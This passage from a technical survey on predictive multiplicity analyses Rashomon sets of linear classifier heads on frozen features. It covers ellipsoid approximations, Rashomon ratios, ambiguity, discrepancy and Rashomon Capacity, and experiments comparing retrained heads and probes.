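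Typical heads can still disagree often. In one example, there are 32 labeled images whose 512 features are independent standard normal variables, and the heads are fitted with squared loss, λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. Every head in the set classifies all 32 images correctly. The best head has a norm of about 0.26, so its score on a new image is usually within a few tenths of zero. For a new image, z′H⁻¹z is about 4,800 and the half-width is about 9.8. Dividing the half-width by 23 gives a standard deviation of 0.43 for a random head's score, which is larger than the best head's typical score. A random head therefore disagrees with the best head on about 33 percent of new images, and two random heads disagree with each other on about 42 percent. These features have no structure, so a new image shares little with the labeled ones. A good pretrained network would make new images resemble labeled images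 of the same kind, which raises the best scores, reduces the novelty and makes random heads agree more often.

Heads drawn uniformly from the ellipsoid may not be typical of the heads that training produces. In 512 dimensions, nearly all of an ellipsoid's volume lies close to its surface, and a uniform draw uses on average 99.6 percent of the allowed extra loss. Training algorithms are designed to minimize the loss and may produce heads much closer to ŵ. Zhong and colleagues saw a similar effect when they refitted models to random subsets of their data and drew an ellipsoid around the results. The fitted weights were often too similar to one another, and the ellipsoid did not match the shape of the Rashomon set even after they rescaled it.

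### Volume, the Rashomon ratio and effective dimension

The volume of an ellipsoid is the volume of a unit ball times the product of the half-lengths of its axes. Writing B(d) for the volume of the unit ball in d dimensions, the Rashomon set has volume

B(d) × (2ε)^(d/2) / √(det H),

where det H is the determinant of H, the product of its eigenvalues. In the wolf example with two features this is π × 0.1/√0.21 = 0.69, the area of the ellipse.

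An area of 0.69 means little without something to compare it to. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, use the *Rashomon ratio*, which is the volume of the accurate models divided by the volume of the whole model class. They propose using it to judge whether an accurate and simple model might exist, because a large set of accurate models may well include a simple one.

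The weights of a linear head can be any size, so someone must first decide where the model class ends. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* does this by excluding every head with a penalized loss above some maximum L_max, for which the loss of the all-zero head is a natural upper limit. The average loss cannot be negative, so the penalty alone must be at most L_max, and every remaining head lies in a ball. With the constants used here, the squared radius of the ball is 2L_max/λ. If g₁, …, g_d are the eigenvalues of Z′WZ/n, the curvature that comes from the labeled examples, the ratio of the two volumes is

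(ε/L_max)^(d/2) × √[ λ/(λ + g₁) × … × λ/(λ + g_d) ].

The first factor depends only on the tolerance and the number of features, while the second shrinks with each direction that the labels constrain. In the wolf example, L_max is 0.5 and the ratio is 0.1 × √(0.1/2.1) = 0.022.

Adding the glare feature changes the first factor to 0.1^1.5 and lowers the ratio to 0.007, yet it makes more inputs contested and leaves every earlier conflict in place. With 512 features and the same ε/L_max, the ratio cannot exceed 10⁻²⁵⁶, even if the labels constrain no direction. A small ratio is therefore compatible with severe multiplicity. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* describes the same tendency, in which simpler model classes have larger ratios because the total number of models rises faster than the number of good ones as a class grows.

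A stronger penalty can also raise the Rashomon ratio while reducing disagreement. The same paper proves that, for squared loss with this kind of penalty, adding normally distributed noise to the features raises the ratio, because the noise acts like a stronger penalty. In the wolf example, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the ratio from 0.022 to 0.030, but it shrinks the area of the ellipse from 0.69 to 0.47 and narrows the range for the wolf on grass from ±1.41 to ±1. The ratio rises only because the ball in the denominator shrinks faster than the ellipse.

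The *effective dimension* is often easier to interpret. It is

g₁/(g₁ + λ) + … + g_d/(g_d + λ).

A direction adds nearly 1 to this sum if the labels dominate the penalty there, and 0 if they have no influence. In the wolf example the sum is 2/2.1 = 0.95, so the two labeled photographs determine about one direction out of two, or one out of three with a glare feature added. The effective dimension cannot exceed the number of labels. In the example with 32 random images it is about 31.8, so the penalty determines the remaining 480 or so dimensions.

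For squared loss, the effective dimension equals the average of z′H⁻¹z over the labeled inputs. The width of the score range at an input z is proportional to the square root of z′H⁻¹z. In the example with random images, z′H⁻¹z averages 31.8 on the labeled images and about 4,800 on new ones, so the heads can vary about 12 times as much on a new image as on a labeled one. Measuring disagreement only on the labeled images would miss most of it.

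### What rescaling does to the volume

Volume in weight space also depends on the units of the features. Multiplying the ground feature by 10 and dividing every head's weight on it by 10 leaves the scores unchanged. The total loss also stays the same if the penalty on that weight becomes 100 times stronger, because the squared weight falls by a factor of 100. The Rashomon set then contains the same classifiers, with the same score ranges and effective dimension, but the area of the ellipse falls from 0.69 to 0.069. Doubling all 512 features of a network, with a matching change in the penalty, would divide the volume by 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, without changing any predictions.

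The Rashomon ratio stays the same in this case if the analyst applies the same transformation to the model class in the denominator, but changes if the analyst keeps a ball of the old radius.

Rescaling a feature changes the classifier if the penalty stays the same. When the ground feature is multiplied by 10 and λ remains 0.1 for both weights, a small weight on the ground produces a large score, so the head can use the ground to fit the labels with a smaller penalty. The best head becomes (0.010, 0.099). It gives the wolf on grass, now (1, −10), a score of −0.98 and classifies it as a dog. The photograph is still contested, with scores ranging from −2.99 to 1.03, but the choice of units has determined which concept the best head mainly relies on. Frozen features keep their scale from pretraining unless practitioners standardize them before fitting a head, as many do. Either choice affects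 which of two concepts the penalty favors.

In *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets*, Coupkova and Boutin (2024) define the Rashomon ratio of an infinite class with respect to a probability distribution over its classifiers, and they describe the choice of distribution as "to a large extent, arbitrary." No uniform distribution exists over all weight vectors, because the weights have no upper limit. For linear classifiers with a constant term, they count only directions, as Gardner did, so each classifier corresponds to a point on a sphere in d + 1 dimensions. They use the uniform distribution on this sphere.

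They apply this to two classes with normally distributed features and the same spread in every direction, and count a classifier as good if its error rate is within 0.05 of the lowest possible. For each boundary, they assign the classes to the two sides in whichever way gives the lower error. When the two class means coincide, the ratio is 1 because all classifiers perform equally badly. As the means move far apart, the ratio approaches 1 again because almost any boundary separates the classes. The ratio is lowest when the means are about two standard deviations apart, at about 0.36 with one feature and 0.18 with two. A large ratio can therefore mean that the task is very easy or that the features contain no information about the labels.

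Using the sphere removes the dependence on the length of the weight vector but not on the units of the features. Stretching one feature moves some classifiers further along the sphere than others. Where training begins with a random draw of classifiers, Coupkova and Boutin recommend using the distribution of that draw, so that the ratio is the chance that one draw is good enough. With a ratio of 0.18, ten draws include a good classifier about 86 percent of the time. They also show that the share of good classifiers in a random sample estimates the ratio, and that 1,000 draws are enough to come within 0.05 of it with at least 98 percent probability. That precision is enough for a ratio of 0.18 but useless for the much smaller ratios common in larger classes. They put the larger ratios in Semenova and colleagues' work at around 10⁻³⁹.

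Another way to avoid arbitrary units is to measure the distance between two heads by how differently they predict, rather than by the difference in their weights. The *Fisher information volume* of a model class uses this kind of distance, calculated from the predicted probabilities on a given set of inputs, so changing the units of a feature doesn't affect it. *Volumes of logistic regression models* (Dowty, 2014) proves that this volume is always finite for logistic regression, so no one has to choose a boundary for the model class. With n observations and q linearly independent features, the volume is at least π^q and at most (n choose q) × π^q.

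When labels are few, this volume leaves out directions of the weights that matter for predictive multiplicity. If 32 labeled vectors are linearly independent, their scores depend on only 32 directions of the weights. With n and q both equal to 32, the lower and upper bounds coincide and the volume is π³² for any such features. The other 480 directions contribute nothing, because moving along them changes no prediction on a labeled image. But moving along them can change predictions on other inputs, so heads that fit the labels can disagree there. A volume meant to reflect predictive multiplicity therefore has to use the inputs on which the classifier will run.

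### Where the quadratic approximation fails

For logistic loss, the ellipsoid is accurate only if the curvature at ŵ is close to the curvature throughout the set. This condition often fails when some head separates the two classes perfectly and the penalty is weak. The best head then has a large norm and makes confident predictions, so the entries of W are close to zero and H is small. A head with a smaller norm makes less confident predictions, and the loss curves more sharply around it than H indicates.

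An example with one feature shows the error. The head is a single weight, and the data are two inputs, 1 with label +1 and −1 with label −1. The table compares the interval of weights from the quadratic approximation with the true Rashomon set.

| Penalty λ | Tolerance ε | Best weight | Quadratic approximation | True set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.63 | 0.98 to 2.28 | 1.01 to 2.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.63 | 0.04 to 3.23 | 0.17 to 3.40 |
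| 0.001 | 0.005 | 5.25 | 3.98 to 6.51 | 4.17 to 6.76 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 5.25 | −0.43 to 10.92 | 2.09 to 15.43 |

With the stronger penalty, the approximation works even at a tolerance of 0.3. With the weaker one, it works at a tolerance of 0.005 but fails at 0.1, where it includes negative weights that misclassify both labeled examples. None of these belong to the true set, because even a weight of zero has an extra loss of 0.67. The approximation also leaves out weights between 10.92 and 15.43 that belong to the set. It can therefore indicate a conflict where every near-optimal head agrees.

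Linear heads on frozen features are likely to run into this problem, because a few labeled examples in hundreds of dimensions are almost always linearly separable. The values in the last row are also not extreme, since Turbal and colleagues train with a penalty parameter of 0.001 and evaluate at tolerances up to 0.1. However, they describe the ellipsoid as a simplification of the true set, and its accuracy on their datasets depends on how well a linear model separates each one.

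Without a penalty, separable data have no best head, and H has a zero eigenvalue in every direction orthogonal to all the labeled vectors. Turbal and colleagues make such a Hessian invertible by adding a small multiple of the identity, αI. The half-width in those directions is then proportional to 1/√α, so the reported range mostly reflects the choice of α. In one variant for neural networks, they raise the added term from 0.001 to 0.1, which makes the ranges ten times narrower wherever the labels provide no curvature.

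The approximation can improve as the tolerance grows. Zhong and colleagues tested the Hessian ellipsoid on four datasets, on criminal reoffending, credit risk, diabetes and intensive care. They compared it with a second ellipsoid whose center and axes they had adjusted by gradient descent to make it as large as possible while keeping nearly all of it inside the true set. After rescaling the two to the same volume, they sampled 10,000 models from each and checked how many had a loss within the limit. The adjusted ellipsoid was more precise, but the Hessian ellipsoid improved as the tolerance grew and sometimes came close to matching it. Because the volumes were equal, this comparison tests the shape and position of the Hessian ellipsoid but provides little evidence about whether its original size was right.

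The adjustment took between 300 and 1,100 seconds on three of their datasets. For a single input, the convex test described earlier finds the true highest and lowest scores without an ellipsoid. It requires two optimizations per input instead of one matrix multiplication, but the extra computation is modest for a few hundred images with frozen features.

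## Measurements of predictive multiplicity on datasets

The shape of the near-optimal set determines how much its heads can disagree. Researchers measuring this disagreement on real data have mostly counted conflicting predictions in tabular datasets about people, such as defendants, borrowers and patients. These datasets have far more rows than features, whereas a frozen-feature dataset can have only a few labeled images with hundreds of features each. The same measures can be used on frozen features, but the percentages found on tabular data may not hold there.

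### The ambiguity metric and discrepancy

Marx and colleagues compare every head with a *baseline*, the head that someone would otherwise deploy. Ambiguity is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes under at least one other head in the Rashomon set. Discrepancy is the largest share of inputs whose predicted label changes when a single head from that set replaces the baseline.

In this example, the baseline misclassifies one of ten labeled inputs, and the tolerance allows one more error. Suppose A and B are the only other heads in the set.

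| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Errors | Changes from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − | | |
| Baseline | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − | − | 1 | |
| Head A | + | + | + | − | + | − | − | − | − | + | 2 | 3 |
| Head B | + | + | − | + | + | − | − | − | − | − | 1 | 2 |

Head A changes the most predictions, 30 percent, so discrepancy is 30 percent. Between them, the two heads change the labels of inputs 3, 4, 5 and 10, so ambiguity is 40 percent. With a tolerance of zero, head A leaves the Rashomon set and both metrics fall to 20 percent.

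The two metrics can differ by much more. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) describes a hypothetical case with 1,000 inputs, a tolerance of one error, and a model class in which, for each input, some model misclassifies only that input. Ambiguity is then 100 percent, but discrepancy is only 0.1 percent if the baseline makes no errors. Linear heads form such a class whenever the 1,000 feature vectors are linearly independent.

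Two heads can disagree on a labeled input only if at least one of them is wrong about it. Discrepancy on labeled data therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, which is at most the tolerance plus twice the baseline's error rate. Head A reaches this limit, at 10 + 2 × 10 = 30 percent.

### Exact results for linear classifiers

Marx and colleagues compute both metrics exactly for linear classifiers using integer programming, which optimizes over variables restricted to whole numbers. For discrepancy, each labeled input has a variable that equals 1 if the new head agrees with the baseline and 0 otherwise. The program searches for the weights that minimize the sum of these variables. One constraint per input ties its variable to the sign of the head's score, and another constraint keeps the head within the tolerance. Each disagreement adds an error if the baseline was right and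 removes one if it was wrong. Head A's three disagreements add two errors and remove one, for a net increase of one.

The ambiguity metric is computed by solving a separate optimization problem for each input to find the most accurate head that reverses the baseline's prediction on that input. The metric counts the inputs for which this head's error rate falls within the tolerance. The same solutions can be reused for every tolerance. If the solver runs out of time, it still returns upper and lower bounds.

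Marx and colleagues applied these programs to eight datasets on criminal defendants and released prisoners in the United States, with 18 to 22 features and between 5,380 and 114,522 records. When classifiers could have a training error up to 1 percentage point above the baseline's, between 4 and 53 percent of people received conflicting predictions, depending on the dataset. One dataset covers rearrests of defendants whom courts had assessed with COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending. On this dataset, ambiguity was 44 percent and discrepancy was 17 percent. On held-out data, the head that changed the most predictions had an error rate of 34.5 percent, compared with 33.4 percent for the baseline, and its predictions differed from the baseline's for 15.1 percent of people.

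A less thorough search would have missed most of these conflicts. Fitting 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties to the same dataset gave an ambiguity of only 10 percent and a discrepancy of 7 percent. Varying the penalty produces only a small subset of the linear classifiers within the tolerance.

We can infer little about frozen features from these percentages, because recidivism is hard to predict and every classifier makes many errors. With a baseline training error of 32.7 percent, the limit above allows a discrepancy of up to 66 percent. A head trained on 32 labeled images usually makes no training errors, and a single error would exceed a tolerance of 1 percentage point. Both metrics are then zero on the labeled images, so an analyst has to measure them on unlabeled inputs.

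Ambiguity is easier to compute when every head must classify all the labeled images correctly, because the program then has no errors to count. For each new input, a linear program checks whether some w satisfies y w·z ≥ 1 on every labeled image and reverses the baseline's label on the new one. Standard software solves this quickly. With 32 labels and 512 features, such a w almost always exists, so the result is informative only if the analyst also limits the norm of w or the penalized loss. Discrepancy remains harder to compute because it still requires an integer variable for each unlabeled input.

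### Measures based on scores

Metrics based on labels count a change in predicted probability from 0.49 to 0.51 as a full conflict but don't count a change from 0.55 to 0.95. The *viable prediction range* records the lowest and highest probability that any near-optimal model gives an input. A logistic head converts a score s into the probability 1/(1 + exp(−s)), so scores from −1.41 to 1.41 become a viable prediction range of 0.20 to 0.80. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) computed such ranges for risk predictions in medicine, lending and criminal justice. Ambiguity was most severe on a sleep apnea dataset, and discrepancy was worst on a rearrest dataset. The results changed considerably with the performance measure used to define the competing models, such as how well they ranked people or how well their probabilities matched observed frequencies.

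Rashomon Capacity summarizes the spread of probabilities in a single number. Suppose someone picks a model at random and then draws a class according to that model's predicted probabilities. If the models agree, the class reveals nothing about which model the person picked, and the more they disagree, the more it reveals. Information theory treats this process as a noisy channel from model to class, and the *capacity* C is the most information, in bits, that the class can carry about the model. For two classes,

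C = max [ H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction) ],

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a prediction p, and the maximum is over all ways of weighting the models. Hsu and Calmon report 2^C, which runs from 1, when all models give the same probabilities, to the number of classes, when each class has a model that predicts it with certainty.

If two models give an input probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, equal weights maximize the channel capacity C by symmetry. The average prediction is then 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.722 bits. C is the difference, 0.278 bits, so the Rashomon Capacity is 2^C = 1.21. For predictions of 0.51 and 0.49, the Rashomon Capacity is only 1.0002, although in both cases the two models assign different labels at a threshold of 0.5.

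The capacity scale is compressed, so two models that predict about 0.29 and 0.71 have a capacity of only about 1.1. Hsu and Calmon regard values above 1.1 as potentially significant. A larger set of models does not necessarily have a larger capacity. Three models that predict 0.45, 0.5 and 0.6 have a capacity of 1.01, while two that predict 0.85 and 0.10 have a capacity of 1.37.

Hsu and Calmon prove that at most one model per class is enough to determine the Rashomon capacity at a given input. With two classes, these are the models with the lowest and highest predictions. For a linear head on frozen features, the endpoints of the score range give both predictions, so neither the range nor the capacity requires a sample of heads.

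### Searching when exact computation is out of reach

Researchers cannot do this for full neural networks, so they search for models that disagree. The simplest method is to retrain the network from different random seeds and keep the models within the tolerance. Hsu and Calmon trained 1,000 networks this way on COMPAS data and kept those with a loss below 0.685, where the lowest loss was 0.68. The remaining networks' predictions for one 53-year-old man with nine prior offenses ranged from 0.20 to 0.89. The tolerance of 0.005 is less strict than it looks, because a model that predicts one half for everyone has a cross-entropy loss of 0.693, and 0.005 is more than a third of the best network's improvement over that.

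Hsu and Calmon's method, *adversarial weight perturbation*, searches directly for models whose predictions conflict. It starts from a trained network and changes the weights in small steps to raise the probability of one class for one input, until the loss reaches the limit. It repeats this for every class and every input. On three tabular datasets and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, it found a higher Rashomon Capacity than retraining from different seeds did.

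They also derive a version for logistic regression that applies to the last layer of a network, and so to frozen features. The first step from the best head moves the weights in the direction H⁻¹z, which is also the direction of the extreme heads of the ellipsoid. This version has no penalty, so users with few labels would have to add one to make the Hessian invertible.

Retraining with the wrong label on a single example revealed little multiplicity, because one example among thousands barely affects the loss and the classifiers mostly did not fit the wrong label. The method could work much better on frozen features with few labels. A linear head with 512 features and 32 labeled examples can usually fit a 33rd example with either label, and comparing the losses of the two fits shows how strongly the other 32 examples support one label over the other.

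*Dropout*, which randomly removes or rescales parts of a network, is much faster than retraining or adversarial perturbation. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) applied it to trained networks with one hidden layer on six tabular datasets of financial and medical data. At the same loss, the altered networks mostly disagreed more than retrained ones. Adversarial perturbation found still more disagreement. Per model, rescaling by random noise was 29 to 306 times faster than retraining and, on the four datasets with timings for both, 1,122 to 5,345 times faster than adversarial perturbation. All three methods find only some of the near-optimal models, so they give lower bounds on multiplicity.

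*DIVERSE* (Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues, 2026) keeps a trained network's weights fixed and inserts layers that rescale and shift its internal signals. A list of 2 to 64 numbers controls all these layers. An evolutionary algorithm searches for lists that change predictions without raising the loss much, concentrating later trials around the best ones. On CIFAR-10, producing 162 candidate models took about 2 minutes, roughly the same as dropout, while retraining took over 3 hours. DIVERSE found more disagreement than dropout on that dataset, but retraining found the most in a majority of comparisons. On CIFAR-10 and a set of chest X-rays, DIVERSE found no acceptable models when the list had 16 or more numbers. Eerlings and colleagues caution that the models it finds may not differ in ways a person could interpret.

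DIVERSE changes the features, so its results do not measure the Rashomon set of a linear head. If it modulated only the final frozen vector, the result would still be a linear head, with each weight multiplied by some factor and the constant shifted. Dropout on a linear head also multiplies the existing weights. The best head gives lens glare a weight of zero, which neither method can change, so neither would find the heads that respond to glare.

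A penalized logistic regression has a single best solution, so retraining a linear head this way on the same data with different seeds returns the same head and reveals no multiplicity. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* reports that retraining and dropout explore the set about equally well for logistic regression, but this may not show that dropout explores it well.

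### Why random sampling misses disagreement

Random steps away from the best head can miss most of the set even when the set is an ellipsoid. Suppose there are 100 features, and the Hessian has curvature 1 in ten directions and 0.001 in the other 90. The longest half-axis is then √(2ε/0.001), about 32 times the shortest. Someone picks a random direction u of length 1 and moves that way until the loss reaches the limit. The distance is

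√(2ε / u′Hu).

Each squared coordinate of u averages 1/100, so u′Hu averages (10 × 1 + 90 × 0.001)/100, or about 0.101. The step is therefore about √(0.001/0.101) ≈ 0.1 times as long as the longest half-axis. Nearly every random direction has a component in the ten steep directions, and that component raises the loss to the limit long before the flat directions would.

This short step is also spread over all 100 directions. For an input whose feature vector points along one flat direction, a typical step changes the score by about 1 percent of the true half-width. After a few hundred such steps, the heads could appear to agree on an input even though the set contains heads that give opposite answers.

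The remedy is to draw a vector v uniformly from a ball of radius √(2ε) and use the head ŵ + H^(−1/2)v. Multiplying by H^(−1/2) stretches the flat directions by a factor of 32 and leaves the steep ones unchanged, so the draws are uniform over the ellipsoid. Their distance from the best head is typically about 94 percent of the longest half-axis, and they typically change the same input's score by about 10 percent of the half-width.

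Even so, the largest score change among 1,000 such draws is usually only about a third of the half-width, so finding the worst case requires the formula for the range of scores.

### Large sets and simpler models

A large Rashomon set can also be useful because it may well include a simple model. On a range of datasets, Semenova, Rudin and Parr estimated the Rashomon ratio from samples of about 250,000 decision trees and compared the accuracy of several standard learning algorithms. Accuracy tended to be similar across algorithms where the ratio was large. The researchers therefore suggest trying several algorithms as an easy check, since similar accuracy indicates that a simpler model may exist. This check is less reliable than the finding behind it, because algorithms could also perform similarly by converging on the same few good models.

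The wolf example shows how the argument works for linear heads. If a head counts as simple when its weights are multiples of 0.3, every point in the plane lies within 0.212 of a simple head. The ellipse found earlier has a shortest half-axis of 0.218, so it contains a circle of that radius and therefore at least one simple head, such as (0.6, 0.3). With 512 features and the same shortest half-axis, this reasoning guarantees only a head whose weights are multiples of 0.019, which is hardly simpler than the original.

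Simplicity does not resolve concept ambiguity either. The animal head and the ground head are equally simple, since each uses a single feature.

Large Rashomon ratios seem common in tabular data on criminal justice, lending and health care. A later paper, *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, attributes them partly to random errors in the labels. Suppose a model is wrong about 5 percent of people and someone flips 20 percent of the labels at random. Its measured error rises to 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23 percent, and the variance of its error on one example rises from 0.048 to 0.177. Measured performance becomes less reliable, so complex models overfit more easily. Analysts who notice this on validation data choose a simpler model class, which usually has a larger Rashomon ratio. The paper also argues that label noise tends to increase the average difference between the predictions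 of models in the Rashomon set.

This explanation depends on noisy labels and on analysts who change the model class in response. On frozen features, the Rashomon set can be large without either. A small number of labels leaves most directions in feature space undetermined even if every label is correct, so disagreement among these classifiers is not evidence of label noise.

### Arbitrary decisions or freedom to choose

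Hsu and Calmon see predictive multiplicity mainly as a harm to individuals. A random seed may lead a bank to refuse someone a loan that an equally accurate model would have approved. The harm grows if a few companies or a government make most decisions of one kind, because the same arbitrary model can then exclude a person everywhere. Hsu and Calmon take this point from the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who also argue that using the most accurate model does no moral harm. The objection therefore applies only when nobody can show that one model is better than the others.

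Some groups may be more exposed to this harm than others, but the pattern is not consistent. Marx and colleagues found conflicting predictions of violent rearrest for 72.9 percent of African Americans and 37.2 percent of Caucasians. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* reports that ambiguity in rearrest predictions was 39 percent for African Americans, 49 percent for Caucasians and 98 percent for Hispanics. These studies used different measures and outcomes, so an analyst would have to check each application separately.

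Other researchers see multiplicity as an opportunity, because a developer can choose among equally accurate models for one that is fairer or easier to understand. Rudin has long argued for choosing an interpretable model on these grounds. Marx and colleagues support such choices when the second criterion is a genuine goal, but not when its only purpose is to break a tie. A second criterion may also leave many models to choose from. When Marx and colleagues selected COMPAS models for similar accuracy across ethnic groups, 102 competing models were still within 1 percent of the best on that criterion.

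In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang, Creel and Wilson (2025) question how much freedom the Rashomon set offers when there are more qualified candidates than places. If 100 people are equally qualified for ten places, there are about 17 trillion equally good ways to fill them. Near-optimal models may reach only a few of these, especially if each model selects the people with the lowest predicted risk. Every model may also rate some qualified people as risky because the models learn from data with the same structural bias. Switching models may therefore not help these people, even though fairer allocations exist. A case study of health care allocation illustrates the gap between the possible allocations and those the models reach.

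The same limit applies to frozen features. If two people have identical feature vectors, every head gives them the same score, even if many heads fit the labels. Multiplicity can be a harm or an opportunity, depending on whether someone has a reason to choose a particular model. A person who meant "wolf" has a reason to prefer the head that relies on the animal to the one that relies on the ground, but a training run that returns one of them by chance gives no reason to prefer it.

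A third response is to send doubtful cases to a person. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, average the predictions of several near-optimal models and calculate a consistency score for each input:

(distance of the average prediction from ½) − (average change in each model's prediction when noise slightly alters the input).

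Suppose three models predict 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and small changes to the input move their predictions by 0.05 on average. The average prediction is 0.8, which is 0.3 away from 0.5, so the score is 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. An expert reviews the case if the score falls below a chosen threshold. If two heads give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for an image of a wolf on grass, the average is 0.5, so the score cannot be above zero and an expert would review the image at any positive threshold.

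Banerjee and colleagues tested the score on fine-tuned language models, in tasks that included recognizing paraphrases and classifying bank customers from tabular data. Using several models instead of auditing a single one substantially reduced the number of wrong predictions that escaped review and only moderately increased the number of reviews. Fairly small groups of models did nearly as well as the full collection.

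Banerjee and colleagues also prove that a small group of models is likely to give a high score to an input that scores highly under the average of the whole Rashomon set. The proof assumes that every model's prediction for that input lies within a set distance of the average. If that distance is 0.1 and the score may fall by at most 0.05, it takes about 170 models to bring the part of the bound that covers differences between models below 1 percent. Banerjee and colleagues describe the bound as conservative, and much smaller groups did well in their experiments. But the guarantee does not cover inputs on which a few near-optimal models differ sharply from the rest, and a small sample may contain none of those models. They also warn that models can agree and still be wrong, so a wolf on grass could pass without review if the frozen features encoded only the ground.

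## Experiments that retrain the head on the same features

Training on the same frozen features and labels can still produce different heads. Several experiments measure this by training many heads and varying only the random choices made during training. A penalized logistic loss has a single best head, so runs with the same penalty produce different heads only if training stopped before reaching the optimum or the runs used different samples of the labeled data.

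### What early stopping leaves behind

Gradient descent starts from some head, often a random one, and repeatedly takes small steps that lower the loss. With squared loss and step size η, along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue h, each step multiplies the distance to the best head by 1 − ηh, so a fraction (1 − ηh)^T of the starting distance remains after T steps. The distance shrinks quickly in steep directions and slowly in flat ones, where near-optimal heads can differ most.

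In the wolf example with a penalty of 0.1, the eigenvalue is 2.1 along (1, 1) and 0.1 along (1, −1). One run starts at (0.5, −0.5) and another at (−0.5, 0.5), both with a step size of 0.1. After 50 steps, about 60 percent of the starting distance along (1, −1) remains, and the heads are roughly (0.78, 0.17) and (0.17, 0.78). The first relies mainly on the animal and gives the wolf on grass a score of 0.6, while the second relies mainly on the ground and gives it −0.6. After 500 steps, both scores are within 0.01 of zero.

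At 50 steps, both heads lie well inside the Rashomon set for ε = 0.05, since each has an extra loss of about 0.009. Halving the starting weights would halve the distance between the two heads without changing the Rashomon set. Disagreement between seeds therefore depends on the starting weights, the step size and the number of steps, none of which appear in the definition of the set, and it gives only a lower bound on multiplicity.

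The starting weights matter even more when labels are few and there is no penalty. Each step of plain gradient descent adds a weighted sum of the labeled feature vectors to the head. With 32 labeled examples and 512 features, training can change the head in at most 32 directions. Its components in the other 480 keep their starting values no matter how long training lasts. If every run starts from zero weights and uses all the labels at each step, all runs produce the same head, so an experimenter would see no disagreement.

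### The drift toward the widest margin

Without a penalty, the logistic loss has no minimum on perfectly separable data. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that under gradient descent the direction of the weights still converges to that of the *maximum-margin head*, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the closest labeled example. A linear support vector machine (SVM) finds this head directly by computing the shortest weight vector that scores every labeled example at least 1 on the correct side of zero.

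This happens because an example's influence on the weights shrinks roughly exponentially as its score grows. The lowest-scoring examples soon dominate each step, which moves the boundary away from them. But the norm of the weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the direction converges very slowly. In the wolf example with logistic loss, no penalty and a step size of 0.1, a run that starts at (0.5, −0.5) is about 11 degrees from the maximum-margin direction, (1, 1), after 1,000 steps and still about 5 degrees away after a million.

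The disagreement about the wolf on grass persists despite this drift. Both labeled vectors lie along (1, 1), so training never changes the head's component along (1, −1), and the wolf on grass keeps its starting score of 1. In a run that starts at (−0.5, 0.5), its score is −1 at every step. The two heads converge to the same direction but always disagree about this photograph. This is possible because the maximum-margin head gives it a score of exactly zero.

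### Why the angle between two heads misleads

Researchers often compare heads by the angle between their weight vectors. This can be misleading because the angle takes no account of how much the inputs vary in each direction. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs on which two heads, w and v, will run. The *Mahalanobis cosine similarity* is

c = w′Σv / √(w′Σw × v′Σv),

which is the correlation between the two heads' scores. If the inputs are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the heads disagree on a share arccos(c)/π of them. To see why, rescale the features so that inputs are equally likely to point in every direction. The two boundaries then cross at an angle of arccos(c), and the heads disagree only on inputs in the two opposite wedges between them.

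Take the heads (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. If the two features are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 0.01, then

c = (1 − 0.01)/(1 + 0.01) = 0.98,

and the heads disagree on about 6 percent of inputs. The second feature varies too little to change many labels. If its variance rises to 1, c falls to zero and the same two heads disagree on 50 percent of inputs. Heads that look almost interchangeable on the source data can therefore conflict on half of the target data.

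Two heads can also be close in angle and still disagree often. The heads (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) are only about 11 degrees apart, but they disagree on half of all inputs if the two features have variances 0.01 and 1.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*) tested this measure on probes of three language models, using 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender classification and general language tasks. For each pair of datasets in a group, they trained one probe on the first dataset and a reference probe on the second, and computed c with the second dataset's covariance. They then measured the first probe's AUROC on held-out data from the second dataset. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

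AUROC rose almost linearly with c. In the main test, on truthfulness datasets, a linear fit on c explained 98 percent of the variation in AUROC, compared with 44 percent for the ordinary cosine. The gap was widest on general language tasks, where the figures were 94 and 6 percent. A version that used each feature's variance but ignored correlations between features explained 0.2 percent there, so standardizing each feature is not enough to fix the ordinary cosine.

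Ying and colleagues explain the straight line with a calculation for two equally common classes whose scores are normally distributed. Let s be the distance between the two classes' mean scores, in standard deviations. The probe's AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the reference probe separates the classes very well, c is close to s/√(4 + s²). AUROC and c level off in similar ways as s grows, so a plot of one against the other is nearly straight. For s = 1, 2 and 3, c is 0.45, 0.71 and 0.83 and AUROC is 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98, which is close to 0.5 + 0.59c in each case.

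The relationship weakens when the classes are unbalanced or hard to separate. It also weakens when the reference probe is the difference between the two class means, and the line then explains 79 percent of the variation. The method needs labels from the second dataset to train the reference probe, so it cannot predict performance on a dataset with no labels. But estimating how often two existing heads disagree requires no labels, because c depends only on the heads and the covariance of the inputs.

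### Using agreement to estimate accuracy

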